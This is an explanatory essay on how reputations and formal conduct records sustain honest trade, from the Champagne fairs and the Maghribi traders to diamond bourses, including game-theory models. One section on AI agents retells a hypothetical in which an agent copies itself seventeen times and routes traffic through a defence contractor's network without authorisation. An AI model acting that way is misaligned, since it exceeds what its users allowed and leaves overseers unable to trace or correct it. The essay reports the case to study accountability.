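# From village memory to formal records of conduct, and what could carry over to AI systems

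## What keeping track of conduct requires

A formal record of conduct is a lasting account of someone's behavior that a designated keeper holds and strangers can consult. Examples include credit files, criminal records and registers of licensed doctors. A small village can do without such records because most people there know how everyone else has behaved and expect to keep meeting one another. It is harder for a buyer to decide whether to trust a seller whom nobody nearby knows.

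Merchants were often in that position at the Champagne fairs, where traders from much of Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries in what is now north-eastern France. As Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) explain in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, merchants brought samples to the fairs and did not always carry enough to meet demand, so they traded promises to deliver goods of the same quality at a later time and place. Suppose a seller shows a good piece of cloth, takes payment for forty more like it, and two months later delivers poor cloth in another town. The buyer can complain to a court at the fair and may well win, but the judgment may be worth nothing if the seller has gone home to a distant city and never comes back.

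Before paying, the buyer has little to go on except the seller's reputation, which is what other people expect the seller to do, based on past conduct. A reputation can protect people only if four things happen. Someone must identify who acted, so that buyers in Provins in the autumn can tell that this is the person who sold bad cloth in Troyes in the spring. Someone must record what happened, in memory or on parchment. The news must reach whoever deals with the seller next. And a bad record must leave the seller worse off.

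A system can do most of this well and still fail. A careful register of cheats is no use against someone who can take a new name in the next town. And people will keep buying salt from a seller they know is dishonest if nobody else within fifty miles has any.

Each job also costs the person who does it something, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Milgrom and colleagues describe these costs. A fraud victim who has already lost money must spend more to gather evidence. A trader who looks into a partner's past helps to deter that partner from cheating others, but pays for the enquiry alone. Someone who joins a boycott turns down a deal that might have been profitable. People therefore need reasons to complain, check and refuse, just as sellers need a reason to be honest.

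### One trade as a prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game theory model in which two people would both gain from cooperating, but each gains more by letting the other down. Milgrom and colleagues use it to represent a single trade, in which each trader either deals honestly or cheats. Each earns 1 if both are honest and 0 if both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β. They assume α − β is less than 2, so a fraud always leaves the two traders with less in total than honest dealing would.

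If the two will meet only once, cheating is the better choice whatever the other does. It earns α instead of 1 against an honest partner, and 0 instead of −β against a cheat. Both therefore cheat and earn 0, although they could have had 1 each. In practice this loss is often hard to see, because the deal never happens. Dixit (2009), in *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity*, points out that fear of a dishonest partner may keep people from making the contract at all.

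The larger β is, the more confident a buyer must be that the seller will be honest. Suppose the buyer intends to be honest, can stay out of the deal and earn 0, and thinks the seller will be honest with probability p. Entering the deal is worth p − (1 − p)β on average, which is positive only if p is greater than β/(1 + β). If the possible loss equals the ordinary profit, the buyer only has to be slightly more than 50 percent sure. If it is nine times the profit, the buyer has to be more than 90 percent sure, and it is hard to be that sure of a stranger.

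Repetition changes the seller's side of the calculation. Suppose two partners trade again and again, and each will refuse all further dealings after a single fraud. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next deal counts against the present one. A profit of 1 in the next deal is worth δ now, a profit of 1 in the deal after that is worth δ², and so on. All the future honest deals together are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which sums to δ/(1 − δ). A trader who cheats today gains α − 1 over honest dealing and gives up that whole stream. So honesty holds between the two partners if

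δ/(1 − δ) ≥ α − 1.

If α = 2, cheating pays twice as much as an honest deal. The extra gain is 1, and the condition holds if δ is at least 0.5. With α = 7, the extra gain is 6, and δ has to be at least 6/7, or about 0.86. If the only reason to discount the future is that the relationship might end, δ is the chance that there will be another deal, and δ/(1 − δ) is the average number of deals still to come. In that case, a trader who could double the profit by cheating stays honest if they can expect an average of at least one more deal, while a trader who could multiply it by seven has to expect at least six.

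The condition assumes that each partner can see what the other did and that neither knows which deal will be the last. If they did know, neither would have a reason to be honest in that last deal, so the threat of losing it could not keep them honest in the deal before, and so on back to the start. Refusing forever is also harsher than necessary. Milgrom and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's result that tit-for-tat, in which each partner copies the other's previous move, can also sustain honest trade when δ is close enough to 1. The condition does not include β, so in this model a fraud that ruins the victim is as tempting as one that merely annoys them, provided the cheat gains the same amount.

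### Who does the punishing

In the two-partner case, the victim punishes the other partner by ending the relationship. That threat means little to the cloth seller at the fair, who may never meet the same buyer again. For that pair, δ is close to zero, so the condition fails for any α noticeably above 1.

In multilateral punishment, traders sanction a seller who cheated someone else, typically by refusing to trade. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) analyses communities in which people keep changing partners and cheating one partner brings sanctions from others. If the other traders hear about the fraud and act on it, the sanction takes effect when the seller next wants to deal with any of them, which for a working merchant is usually soon.

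Enforcement can also be private or public. Traders and their associations can enforce rules privately by expelling a member or refusing to deal with an offender, while courts and officials have coercive power and can seize goods or jail a debtor. Private enforcement can also be a paid service, sometimes provided by criminals. In the Reserve Bank of India's *Governance Institutions and Development*, the text of a lecture, two parties who need help to reach a deal both pay a commission to Peppe, a mafioso, to make them agree.

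If an official can take a dishonest seller's cloth and give it to the victim, other merchants don't need to know about the fraud or do anything about it. Milgrom and colleagues therefore argue that the state contributed to trade mainly by making enforcement cheaper, since in their account merchants already had a working system of private judges and boycotts. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute that account in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* They conclude that public institutions enforced contracts at these medieval fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. If they are right, the success of the fairs is poor evidence that reputation can support long-distance trade without public enforcement.

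### AI systems, and why copies are awkward

AI systems now buy things, send messages and change code for people, and strangers have to decide whether to deal with these systems. An AI system that acts on someone's behalf is called an AI agent. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the person or firm that puts it to work, such as an airline that uses it to answer customers. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, which the developer releases under a name and number. An instance is one running copy of a version, with its own task and context. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) treats an instance as roughly equivalent to one chat session.

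One version of a model can run as a very large number of instances. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in a 2024 comment reposted by Simon Willison that tens of thousands of identical servers all load the same unchanging model file. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows for two instances of Claude negotiating against each other on behalf of different people, and for an instance directing its own subagents.

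This makes it hard to establish who acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that lets an AI agent improve its slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent that gave a Claude build number had authorised one of the routings, but nobody claims that agent, and some of the others no longer exist. The obvious ways to tell such agents apart are unreliable. Chan and colleagues note that any attacker can copy an AI system's name into a request, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that internet addresses may not reliably identify an instance.

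Even with perfect logs, somebody has to choose the bearer, meaning the person, firm, group or system that the record belongs to and that any sanction falls on. For a record of incidents, Chan and colleagues list several possible bearers, including a single instance, the user, one dated version of a system, and all its versions together. A record of one instance is precise, but the instance may no longer exist an hour later. A record of a whole version covers far more conduct, but some of that conduct will reflect what particular users asked for, and the record may go out of date at the next release because versions can differ. Anthropic compared the values that two versions of Claude expressed and found that Opus 4.6 leaned toward deference and brevity, while Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution and depth.

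Making a bad record deter misconduct is harder still. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are content so long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving, and only a penalty on both will work. The effect of a sanction on one AI instance likewise depends on whether the copies pursue the same goals, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether they do.

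Under the two-partner condition, an instance that ends with its task has a δ of zero because it has no next deal to lose. The version has an enormous number of deals ahead, and Anthropic describes Claude as being in "an unusually repeated game" because it interacts with so many people. Which description fits depends on whether a loss of trust in the version affects what a single instance does. That is a question about the model's behavior, and it can't be answered by calculation. Developers and deployers are easier to find and fine, but Arbel and colleagues point out that they may have taken reasonable care and still been unable to predict what the agent would do.

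### The order of events

People have done these jobs in quite different ways. Villages relied on memory and talk. In the eleventh century, coalitions of merchants around the Mediterranean shared news about the agents who handled their goods abroad. Between the 1100s and the 1300s, many European towns could hold a visiting merchant liable for a fellow townsman's debt, and fair courts heard merchants' disputes from the 1100s into the 1400s. From the 1600s onward, traders' gossip about who paid their debts slowly developed into written credit reports and eventually credit bureaus. States developed criminal record systems in the 1800s, and modern professional licensing spread from about the 1850s. Online marketplaces began collecting ratings from buyers and sellers after 1995, and by 2026 there were registries for AI agents.

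Formal law has not fully replaced informal institutions. According to the lecture that the Reserve Bank of India published, most countries, including advanced ones, still have a mixture of the two. Someone who hires a builder today may ask a neighbour, read the online reviews and look up the builder's licence, and can still go to court if the roof leaks. Milgrom and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that state enforcement "eventually replaced" the system of judges and reputations. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms*, which models the shift from informal to formal institutions, makes the more careful claim that social networks and norms become less effective relative to the state's legal system as trade expands. That can happen without their disappearing. Private arrangements also did not always come first, if Edwards and Ogilvie are right that public authorities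 were already enforcing contracts at the Champagne fairs in the thirteenth century, when the fairs were at their height.

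## Village memory and why growth weakened it

In a medieval English village, what people generally believed about someone could count as evidence in court. The Latin word for this in court records is *fama*, or common fame. Church courts could open an inquiry because of it, and litigants cited it to support or discredit a witness. Durham University's *Medieval England had a defamation problem* lists ostracism, legal obstacles and financial hardship among the consequences of "ill fame".

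Villagers also had legal duties to act on what they knew about one another. *Trials in manorial courts in late medieval England* (Mulholland, 2022) describes the leet, a local court that met twice a year and checked that every male over twelve belonged to a compulsory group called a tithing. According to ORB, an online reference book for medieval studies, members of a tithing were all responsible for identifying any illegal act by one of them. There was no police force, so a victim or witness had to raise the alarm, known as the "hue and cry", and the men of the tithing had to join the hunt (BBC). The leet punished people who failed to raise the hue and cry or raised it without good reason.

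At each session, a jury of villagers named those who had committed assault, brewers who had broken the rules on ale, and people who had prowled at night or left foul rubbish in the street. Most offenders paid a fine, often sixpence or a shilling. The leet could also put them in the stocks or pillory, or make them ride around in a dung cart, which also made the offence known to the neighbours.

Reputation mattered most directly in oath-helping, which lawyers call compurgation. A defendant swore to be innocent, and a set number of other people then swore that this oath was trustworthy. This appears in the rolls as going to law "six handed" or "twelve handed". The helpers were vouching for the defendant, so they did not need to have seen anything. A defendant whom the neighbours distrusted would struggle to find enough helpers. Manor courts still used the method in the fifteenth century, but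 by then litigants increasingly preferred a jury and would pay for one. Mulholland found no reason for this stated in the rolls, and suggests that people may have lost respect for oaths or realised that a dishonest person could have plenty of unscrupulous friends.

### Slander, faction and strangers

A system that relies on what people say about each other is vulnerable to lies. In 1249, a villager named Adam Moses gave half a sextary of wine for an inquest into whether Henry Ayulf had insulted him and accused him of larceny. Church law also offered a remedy under a 1222 rule from the Council of Oxford, quoted by Durham University, which covered malicious accusations of crime against anyone "not of ill fame among good and serious men". On that wording, the rule protected only people who still had a good name, so someone whose neighbours already believed an earlier lie might have had no case.

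Jurors could also abuse their position. By the fourteenth century, people accused by a leet jury could not challenge the accusation, so it mattered a great deal who sat on the jury. Historians disagree about whether a broad cross-section of villagers held such offices or a few elite families monopolised them, as *‘Open’ or ‘Closed’?* explains. They also disagree about what the courts were for. According to the historian Postles, some scholars see the courts as a way for neighbours to restore harmony, while others see them as a means for lords to extract wealth from peasants. The rolls can't easily settle this, because the fines went to the lord and, as Mulholland points out, the clerks who compiled the rolls were mainly keeping financial records. A fine for straying pigs shows that the lord collected money, but much less about whether the neighbours thought the fine was fair.

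Outsiders were at the greatest disadvantage. Good conduct in one village counted for little in another if nobody there had heard about it. Someone from another manor might be unable to find any local oath-helpers, however honest they had been at home. Courts also fined villagers for taking in strangers. Some newcomers still became influential in their new communities in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries.

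A similar boundary appears in modern research on villages. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey, describes a study of rural western Kenya by Miguel and Gugerty. School committees in more ethnically diverse areas put less pressure on parents who had fallen behind with their fees, and schools there had less money. Miguel and Gugerty concluded that people could use social sanctions within an ethnic group but not across groups. Diverse areas might differ in other ways, but an experiment in Kampala by Habyarimana and colleagues supports their reading. Participants deciding how much to give another person favoured their own group only when the recipient could see who was giving.

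### From memory to parchment

Medieval communities also used memory to settle who owned what. Michael Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record* (1979, revised 2013) traces how this changed in England between 1066 and 1307. At the start of the period, people who needed to know about the past usually asked their elders. By the end of it, under Edward I, the king's lawyers were arguing that only a written charter could prove a lord's privilege. Few lords had an exact enough charter, and in the 1290s the government had to accept possession "from time out of mind" as valid. By then even serfs used charters to transfer property to each other. Clanchy estimates that scribes may have written eight million charters for smallholders and serfs in the thirteenth century.

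Clanchy also measured the growth of royal paperwork by how much wax the chancery, the office that wrote the king's letters, used to seal them. *The English Royal Chancery in the Thirteenth Century* (2023) reports that it used a little over 3 pounds a week in the late 1220s and over 30 pounds a week by the late 1260s. These figures indicate how much the king's officials wrote, but most of that writing had nothing to do with whether a particular villager was honest.

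*Understanding Edwardian villagers use of law* (Briggs and Schofield, 2022) summarises research comparing manor court records from the 1250s and 1260s with those from the end of Edward I's reign. Over those decades, juries took over work from the whole body of villagers who attended court, oath-helping declined, and courts relied more on their own written records as evidence.

People did not trust documents at first. Clanchy explains in *Tenacious Letters* that a traditionalist preferred a man's own word, spoken in front of reliable witnesses, then a messenger carrying his ring or knife, and only then a piece of writing. In a dispute at Canterbury in 1102, one side argued that the word of three bishops outweighed letters from the pope, which they called "sheepskins blackened with ink". Memory also had the advantage that people could let an old custom lapse without anyone noticing that the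 rule had changed, whereas a document could be forgotten for centuries and still be legible when someone found it.

Clanchy explains all this mostly by the actions of government. Royal officials demanded documents, and knights and townspeople began keeping their own in response. He describes record-making as at first "a product of distrust". The spread of records therefore doesn't prove that villages had become too big for memory.

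People also keep relying on neighbours after they have courts and written law. In *Order Without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described how residents of Shasta County, in rural northern California, dealt with straying cattle. The law on who had to pay for the damage varied across the county, but residents mostly ignored it and followed their own rule that owners should control their animals. They kept a rough mental tally of favours and damage, complained about people who let it get too far out of balance, and hardly ever sued. *Legal Institutions and Informal Networks* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2006) cites Ellickson's ranchers, along with Wisconsin businessmen and Taiwanese entrepreneurs, as people who relied more on personal relationships than on legal enforcement. The ranchers' situation was unusually well suited to this because neighbouring landowners expect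 to deal with each other for years. They could also have gone to court as a last resort, so the study does not show that informal rules would have been enough without law.

### What happens when nobody shares news

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 11,175 pairs among 150 people and about 50 million among 10,000. The population grows 67-fold, but the number of relationships in which someone might cheat grows almost 4,500-fold. A villager who listens to gossip may know a good deal about the relationships among 150 people, but nobody can keep track of those among 10,000.

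Suppose people hear nothing at all about other people's dealings. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson model this case. In each round, one member of a society gets to choose a partner and picks whoever offers the most valuable deal. A victim of cheating never deals with the cheat again, but nobody else finds out. More partners mean better deals to choose from. They also make each partner easier to lose, because a cheat who has n partners gives up only one of them. If q is a person's chance of being the one who chooses in a given round, and b is the extra gain from cheating, honesty survives only while the number of partners is no more than

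qδ/(b(1 − δ)).

In a society of 100 people, q is 0.01. If δ is 0.999 and b is 0.5, measured as a fraction of each trader's share of the best possible deal, a person can have at most 19 partners. If the gain from cheating doubles, the limit falls to 9.

### How little a stranger needs to know

The limit is much looser if people learn something about a partner before they deal. Milgrom and colleagues prove this for traders who change partners every round and may never meet the same person twice. In their model, everyone deals honestly, except that a trader in good standing cheats a new partner who broke the rules in the last round. The offender still has to deal honestly and take the loss, and then returns to good standing.

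The payoffs from the previous section (1 for an honest deal, α for cheating an honest partner, −β for the victim) show when people will stick to this. A trader in good standing who cheats gains α − 1 now. In the next round they lose β instead of earning 1, which costs δ(1 + β) in present terms. The offender has a temptation too, which is to refuse the punishment by cheating back. That saves β now, but it leaves them an offender for another round and so also costs δ(1 + β). Neither temptation pays if

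δ ≥ the larger of β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β).

This is Theorem 1 of their paper. With α = 2 and β = 1, both fractions are 1/2, so δ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.6, cheating brings 2 now and a loss worth 0.6 in the next round, for a total of 1.4, while honesty brings 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. At δ = 0.4, the totals swap, so cheating brings more than honesty.

Two lifelong partners also needed a δ of 0.5 when α was 2, but here δ refers to the next deal with anyone. The victim's loss, β, now matters too, unlike in the two-partner case. With α = 2 and β = 9, δ has to be at least 0.9. The prospect of losing 9 easily deters a first offence, but it also makes an offender very reluctant to turn up and be punished.

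Under the theorem, bystanders also have a reason to punish. Punishing is profitable in this model because the punisher cheats someone who is dealing honestly. Joining a boycott leaves a person worse off, so the community must also be ready to punish anyone who refuses to join.

All this depends on knowing whether the partner broke the rules last time. Knowing whether they cheated isn't enough, because the rules required traders to cheat an offender. A trader must also know something about the partner's previous partner, and Milgrom and colleagues note that this takes at least two rounds of history. They also prove that if traders never meet twice, know nothing about each other's past, and can't affect their future partners even indirectly, everyone cheats at every opportunity.

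### Retaliation that spreads, and labels

Kandori found an exception for communities of limited size, where cooperation is possible even if people know only what has happened to them personally. Everyone starts out honest, but anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating everyone else, and their victims do the same. Because the community is limited in size, cheating can eventually spread until the person who started it can no longer find an honest partner, and fear of this keeps people honest.

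Retaliation spreads quickly, even in a large population. The number of people retaliating roughly doubles in each early round, so at that pace it would pass 100 in about seven rounds and 8,000 in about thirteen. The weakness is that a single mistake can set it off. Milgrom and colleagues report that Kandori himself considered the system "brittle". The economist Glenn Ellison later found a version that recovers from rare mistakes by restarting cooperation from time to time. Wolitzky explains that this repair works for a given population when mistakes are very rare, but fails if the population keeps growing while each person's error rate stays the same.

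People who always cheat, whatever the consequences, do even more damage. If one person in a thousand is like this, a village of 150 has an 86 percent chance of containing none of them, while a town of 10,000 will have about ten. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that if each person has any fixed chance of being a habitual cheat, average earnings in a large enough anonymous population end up close to what people would earn if everyone cheated, however patient they are. In a big population, one more cheat makes almost no difference to how everyone else behaves, so an ordinary trader can also cheat every time without noticeable consequences. Since every ordinary trader can reason this way, almost all of them cheat.

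Kandori's more promising result is that people can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement if each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates it systematically. A simple version in Wolitzky's survey has two labels, good and bad. People keep a good label by cooperating with others who have one and punishing those who don't. A clerk could manage the 10,000 labels needed for a town of 10,000, but nobody could write an account of its 50 million relationships.

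If a label records only what a person did, and not what their partners were like, people can't tell justified punishment from cheating. In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, such labels can't reliably support any honesty. Letting people refuse to deal with each other largely solves this problem. Nobody is tempted to refuse a partner they expect to be honest, so nobody needs to work out whether a refusal was justified. A community that punishes by boycott can therefore use simpler records than one that punishes by retaliation.

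### Why large populations need detailed information

People who recognise each other can do without labels if each pair meets often, since everyone can then treat each relationship separately. Wolitzky and Sugaya show that this fails when people trade often but rarely with the same partner. Each deal reveals only what one person did, so keeping track of 10,000 people takes a number of rounds proportional to 10,000, and a punishment delayed that long deters nobody. A few extra facts per round do not help unless their number grows with the population.

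Wolitzky concludes that large societies need sanctions aimed at particular individuals, and therefore need a great deal of information about individuals. Earlier theory had suggested that communities needed very little. In theory, gossip can supply the information. If two people who meet can pass on their opinion of everyone else, each conversation carries more news as the population grows, and cooperation becomes possible again. But the proof assumes that people can remember and repeat the standing of everyone in town. It also shows only that an honest outcome is possible, so a town might still settle into a dishonest one.

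Distance makes honest trade harder to sustain because news about a cheat is less likely to reach people farther away. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, studies traders who could gain more from distant partners but mostly meet and hear about people close by. Everyone deals honestly only if their world is small enough. Beyond that size, honest trade usually shrinks to pairs who are fairly near each other.

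*Economic Governance 2*, a set of lecture slides by Dixit (2007), uses a circle of traders to explain why honesty can break down as a group grows. At the critical size, a trader at the top of the circle is just barely willing to be honest with the person at the bottom. Adding more people at the bottom separates traders who used to be neighbours there, leaving one on the left and the other on the right. If the trader at the top cheats the one on the left, the one on the right may no longer hear about it, which makes cheating more tempting. The newcomers also bring valuable deals that a cheat could lose, which makes cheating less tempting, but in Dixit's calculations the loss of news matters more for plausible values.

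Courts could fill the gap, but they cost money. In Dixit's model, paying for outside enforcement is worthwhile only in a large enough world, and even then people may end up worse off than in a small community that governs itself. Worlds of intermediate size do worst, because they are too big for gossip to work well but not big enough to justify the cost of courts. Dixit acknowledges that the model compares communities of different sizes rather than following one as it grows, so it can't show how a town would get through the middle stage. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model suggests that the change could be abrupt. Making law cheaper has little effect on informal trading networks at first, but once the cost is low enough, a small further drop sharply changes both the size of those networks and how often people use the courts.

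## Merchant coalitions in the eleventh-century Mediterranean

In the eleventh century, a merchant in Fustat, or Old Cairo, could send flax to Palermo in Sicily without traveling with it. An agent in Palermo would sell the flax and send back the money, or use it to buy other goods. This let the merchant trade in several ports at once, but the journey could take 13 to 50 days, and the merchant could not see the sale. As Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) explain in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, the agent could report a lower price than the buyer had paid and keep the difference. The merchant would struggle to detect this from the agent's letter, since an honest agent who had sold in a bad market would write much the same thing.

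Historians know about this trade mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom attached to a synagogue in Fustat. Jews left writings there that might contain the name of God, along with many business papers. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, counts 818 documents about known traders in the collections that the historian Moshe Gil published, most of them letters between merchants and agents. The Maghribis, who wrote the great majority of the business letters, were Jewish merchants with roots in the Muslim lands west of Egypt. They traded flax, copper, olive oil and textiles.

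About three-quarters of the merchants' agency arrangements were "formal friendships", in which they did each other services without pay. These services could be very different in kind. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein, 2019) gives an example in which a minor trader spends two weeks gathering flax for an important one, who writes him a short letter of introduction in return. Neither could sue the other for doing the job badly.

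### Why a known cheat costs more to hire

The economic historian Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the Maghribis kept these agents honest by forming a coalition whose members hired only other members as agents. Their letters carried news of how each agent had behaved, and an agent who cheated one member would get no more work from any of them. If that agent went on trading as a merchant, other members could cheat them in turn without harming their own reputations. This was a serious threat because 71 percent of the traders in Greif's sample acted as both merchants and agents, so a cheat usually had goods or money in other members' hands.

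In Greif's formal model, from *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), merchants have a selfish reason not to hire someone who has cheated another merchant, even though joining a boycott normally means giving up a profitable deal.

A simplified version shows how it works. An honest agent earns a wage W every season and keeps the job, so the wages are worth W/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat takes goods worth A instead of this season's wage and loses the job. In each later season, the cheat has a chance h of finding another merchant to work for, and earns nothing until then. Once rehired, the cheat stays honest and keeps the new job. If U is what these prospects are worth at the start of the next season, then U = hW/(1 − δ) + (1 − h)δU. Honesty pays if W/(1 − δ) is at least A + δU, which simplifies to

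W ≥ A(1 − δ(1 − h)).

Suppose A is 100 dinars and δ is 0.9. If nobody will rehire a cheat, h is 0 and a wage of 10 dinars is enough. If a cheat has an even chance of finding work each season, the wage has to be 55. If a cheat can always find a new job the next season, it has to be the full 100.

Jobs also ended for innocent reasons, such as a merchant's bankruptcy. Suppose this happens after 20 percent of seasons, and that an honest agent then finds new work at once while a known cheat finds none. A wage of 10 still keeps the honest agent honest, but a merchant who hired a known cheat would have to pay 28, because the cheat expects the job to be short and has no reputation to protect. Each merchant therefore does better by refusing to hire the cheat, even if they think the cheat is no more dishonest by nature than anyone else, so the boycott holds without anyone having to punish merchants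 who break it.

The argument depends on what merchants expect of each other. If they all expect others to hire an agent who has cheated, that agent has as much to lose as any other and costs no more to hire, so no merchant has a reason to refuse him. Greif believes this was the case in twelfth-century Genoa, where merchants relied on courts and on the value of each separate relationship.

Most Maghribi agents drew no wage, which is an obvious problem for Greif's theory that the fear of losing future wages kept agents honest. When Bernstein asked him about this, Greif suggested that merchants might have provided the bonus by serving their friends especially well. She objects that better service would have obliged the friend to do more in return, which makes it a poor substitute for a bonus. *Enforcing cooperation among medieval merchants* (Harbord, 2006) reworks the model to include formal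 friendships and finds that it predicts unpaid service. An agent can fear losing future favours as much as future wages, so the lack of wages does not refute the theory.

### The accusation against Abūn

In 1055, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Maghribi in Jerusalem, wrote to Hayyim, a leading Sicilian merchant he had done business with. Someone had accused Abūn of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, and Hayyim was now ashamed to receive his letters. Abūn complained that the sum grew as people repeated the story, from a hundred gold coins to five hundred and then a thousand. He suspected that Nahray ben Nissim, the most prominent merchant in Fustat, was not replying for fear of being criticized for associating with him. In another letter, Abūn wrote that nobody in those lands would go into business with him.

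Greif treats this as multilateral punishment, since the people who shunned Abūn did not say he had cheated them. Edwards and Ogilvie disagree in the published version of their paper, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. According to Greif's reply, they argue that someone had accused Abūn in a court of law of robbing the government. Greif answers that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered, and that Abūn was only worried about what would happen if the rumours reached the authorities. Judges could also sit in a majlis, so the word alone does not show whether there was a trial, but Greif finds no other sign of one.

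However, Abūn was not completely cut off. Bernstein points out that four years later Abūn was still writing to Nahray and asking him to forward a letter to Hayyim. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates, so gossip lost him much of his business even if he was innocent.

### Courts and missing letters

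Edwards and Ogilvie say that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They point out that the Maghribis could use Jewish courts and then appeal to the Muslim authorities, who sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Merchants who were formal friends usually also had legal partnerships with each other, with agreed shares of profit and loss. In the published version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce agreements.

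Greif replied that 29 of the 745 documents in Gil's main collection were court documents, and that at most six of these, or 0.8 percent of the whole collection, concerned disputes over trade. He also accused Edwards and Ogilvie of making a few cases look like many. By his count, their references lead back to only four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents, all in Jewish courts, and one of these disputes appears 13 times in 16 footnotes.

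These figures suggest that merchants rarely sued their agents, but they don't show that the courts were weak, because, as Greif acknowledges, a court that everyone feared would also hear few cases. The evidence for his coalition has the same problem, since if the threat of a boycott always worked, there would be no boycotts on record. His evidence about what the courts could do is a better guide to their strength. Jewish courts awarded no damages and charged no interest on late payments, and they had trouble tracking down agents who had moved away.

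Around 1040, Ya'qūb ibn 'Allān, in Fustat, accused his Tunisian agent Yaḥyā of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale. He had already appealed to the court several times, and now threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. A power of attorney then arrived in Tunisia, and the man who received it showed it to everyone. People who owed Yaḥyā money stopped paying him. Greif takes this as proof of the power of reputation, while Bernstein notes that the sanction was not purely private. Both seem right, since the legal document harmed Yaḥyā by changing what his neighbours thought of him.

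The Geniza papers are also far from a random sample. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that people were less likely to leave papers from Muslim courts there, because those papers were in Arabic script. Greif replies that many documents in Arabic script survived there, including at least 16 legal papers that record business ties between people of different faiths.

Bernstein identifies a bias that is harder to dismiss. About 85 percent of the letters went to Nahray, to an earlier merchant prince called Ibn Awkal, or to other Fustat traders who dealt directly with them. These merchants' agents had the most to fear from a bad report, so the letters probably make reputation look more effective than it was between, say, a small trader in Palermo and another in Tunisia. All five disputes that Greif relies on involve a large or well-connected merchant. However, very few letters sent *from* Fustat survive,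 and a Fustat merchant would have used such letters to warn people elsewhere about a cheat. The shortage of accusations in the Geniza is therefore weak evidence against Greif.

### A network without a club

Both sides cite Goldberg. In work that Greif quotes, she wrote that the merchant community, rather than the legal system, did much of the enforcement among agents. In later work that Bernstein quotes, she called threats to reputation "a very minor plank" on top of markets and law. She pointed out that merchants rarely discussed anyone's honesty in their letters and put a lot of effort into witnesses, notaries and written contracts.

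Bernstein thinks the paperwork fits a reputation system just as well. Witnesses and contracts make it easier for other traders to see what two people agreed and whether they kept to it. Merchants also usually left the year off their letters, although a court would not accept a letter without it.

Her own explanation does not depend on a coalition. Traders in each port knew each other well, and a few people with contacts abroad connected the ports. These included the great merchants and the "merchants' representatives", who stored goods, handled mail and helped settle quarrels. Someone in Tunisia who wanted to know about a trader in Fustat could ask one of the Tahertis, a powerful Tunisian family, who could ask Nahray. News could travel this way without a membership list or the power to expel anyone. Beyond the postal routes, more than half of the transactions that merchants described led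 to a complaint or a loss. This fits the idea that news kept agents honest, although remote places may also have been riskier for other reasons.

Bernstein accepts that the surviving letters can't prove the network had this shape. She also thinks the network did a poor job of restraining the biggest merchants. Ibn Awkal once sent silver to the Tahertis and asked them to forward it for sale in Spain. They melted it down for their own purposes, and the two families kept doing business with each other for another four years.

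The letters support a looser arrangement than the coalition Greif described in 1989, in which every member agreed never to hire a known cheat. Bernstein found no case of complete exclusion in the letters available in English, and Greif has told her that his theory does not require one. The more modest claim that traders feared for their reputation among people they had not cheated has good support, and it is compatible with some use of courts.

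### Diamond dealers and the two-tier market

Modern diamond dealers have real membership lists. Bernstein studied these dealers in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), and Dixit (2004), in *Two-Tier Market Institutions*, uses her findings to ask how private enforcement can cover a larger market. The New York Diamond Dealers Club had about 2,000 members and belonged to a world federation of twenty exchanges, or bourses. Each bourse oversees its own market and arbitrates disputes. In New York, only 30 to 40 trades a year ended in an arbitration judgment. If a trader refuses to pay, every bourse in the federation receives the trader's name and photograph and displays them in its clubroom.

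According to Bernstein, the bourse keeps both the arbitration and its outcome secret unless the loser refuses to comply, so traders who pay what they owe keep their privacy. The formal record that strangers see therefore contains very little, but it is easy to verify. Abūn's critics could inflate a hundred coins to a thousand, but whether someone has paid a judgment is much harder to exaggerate. The photograph also makes it harder for a trader to come back under another name.

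Dixit's model shows why it helps to divide the work between local bourses and a small upper body. He again places traders around a circle, this time with circumference C and D trades per unit of length. Distance can be geographic, but it can also stand for cultural or social differences that make people harder to monitor. Checking a trade costs φ times its distance from the monitor. A single monitor must check trades up to C/2 away in both directions, at a total cost of

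φDC²/4.

If the circle doubles in size, there are twice as many trades but the cost quadruples.

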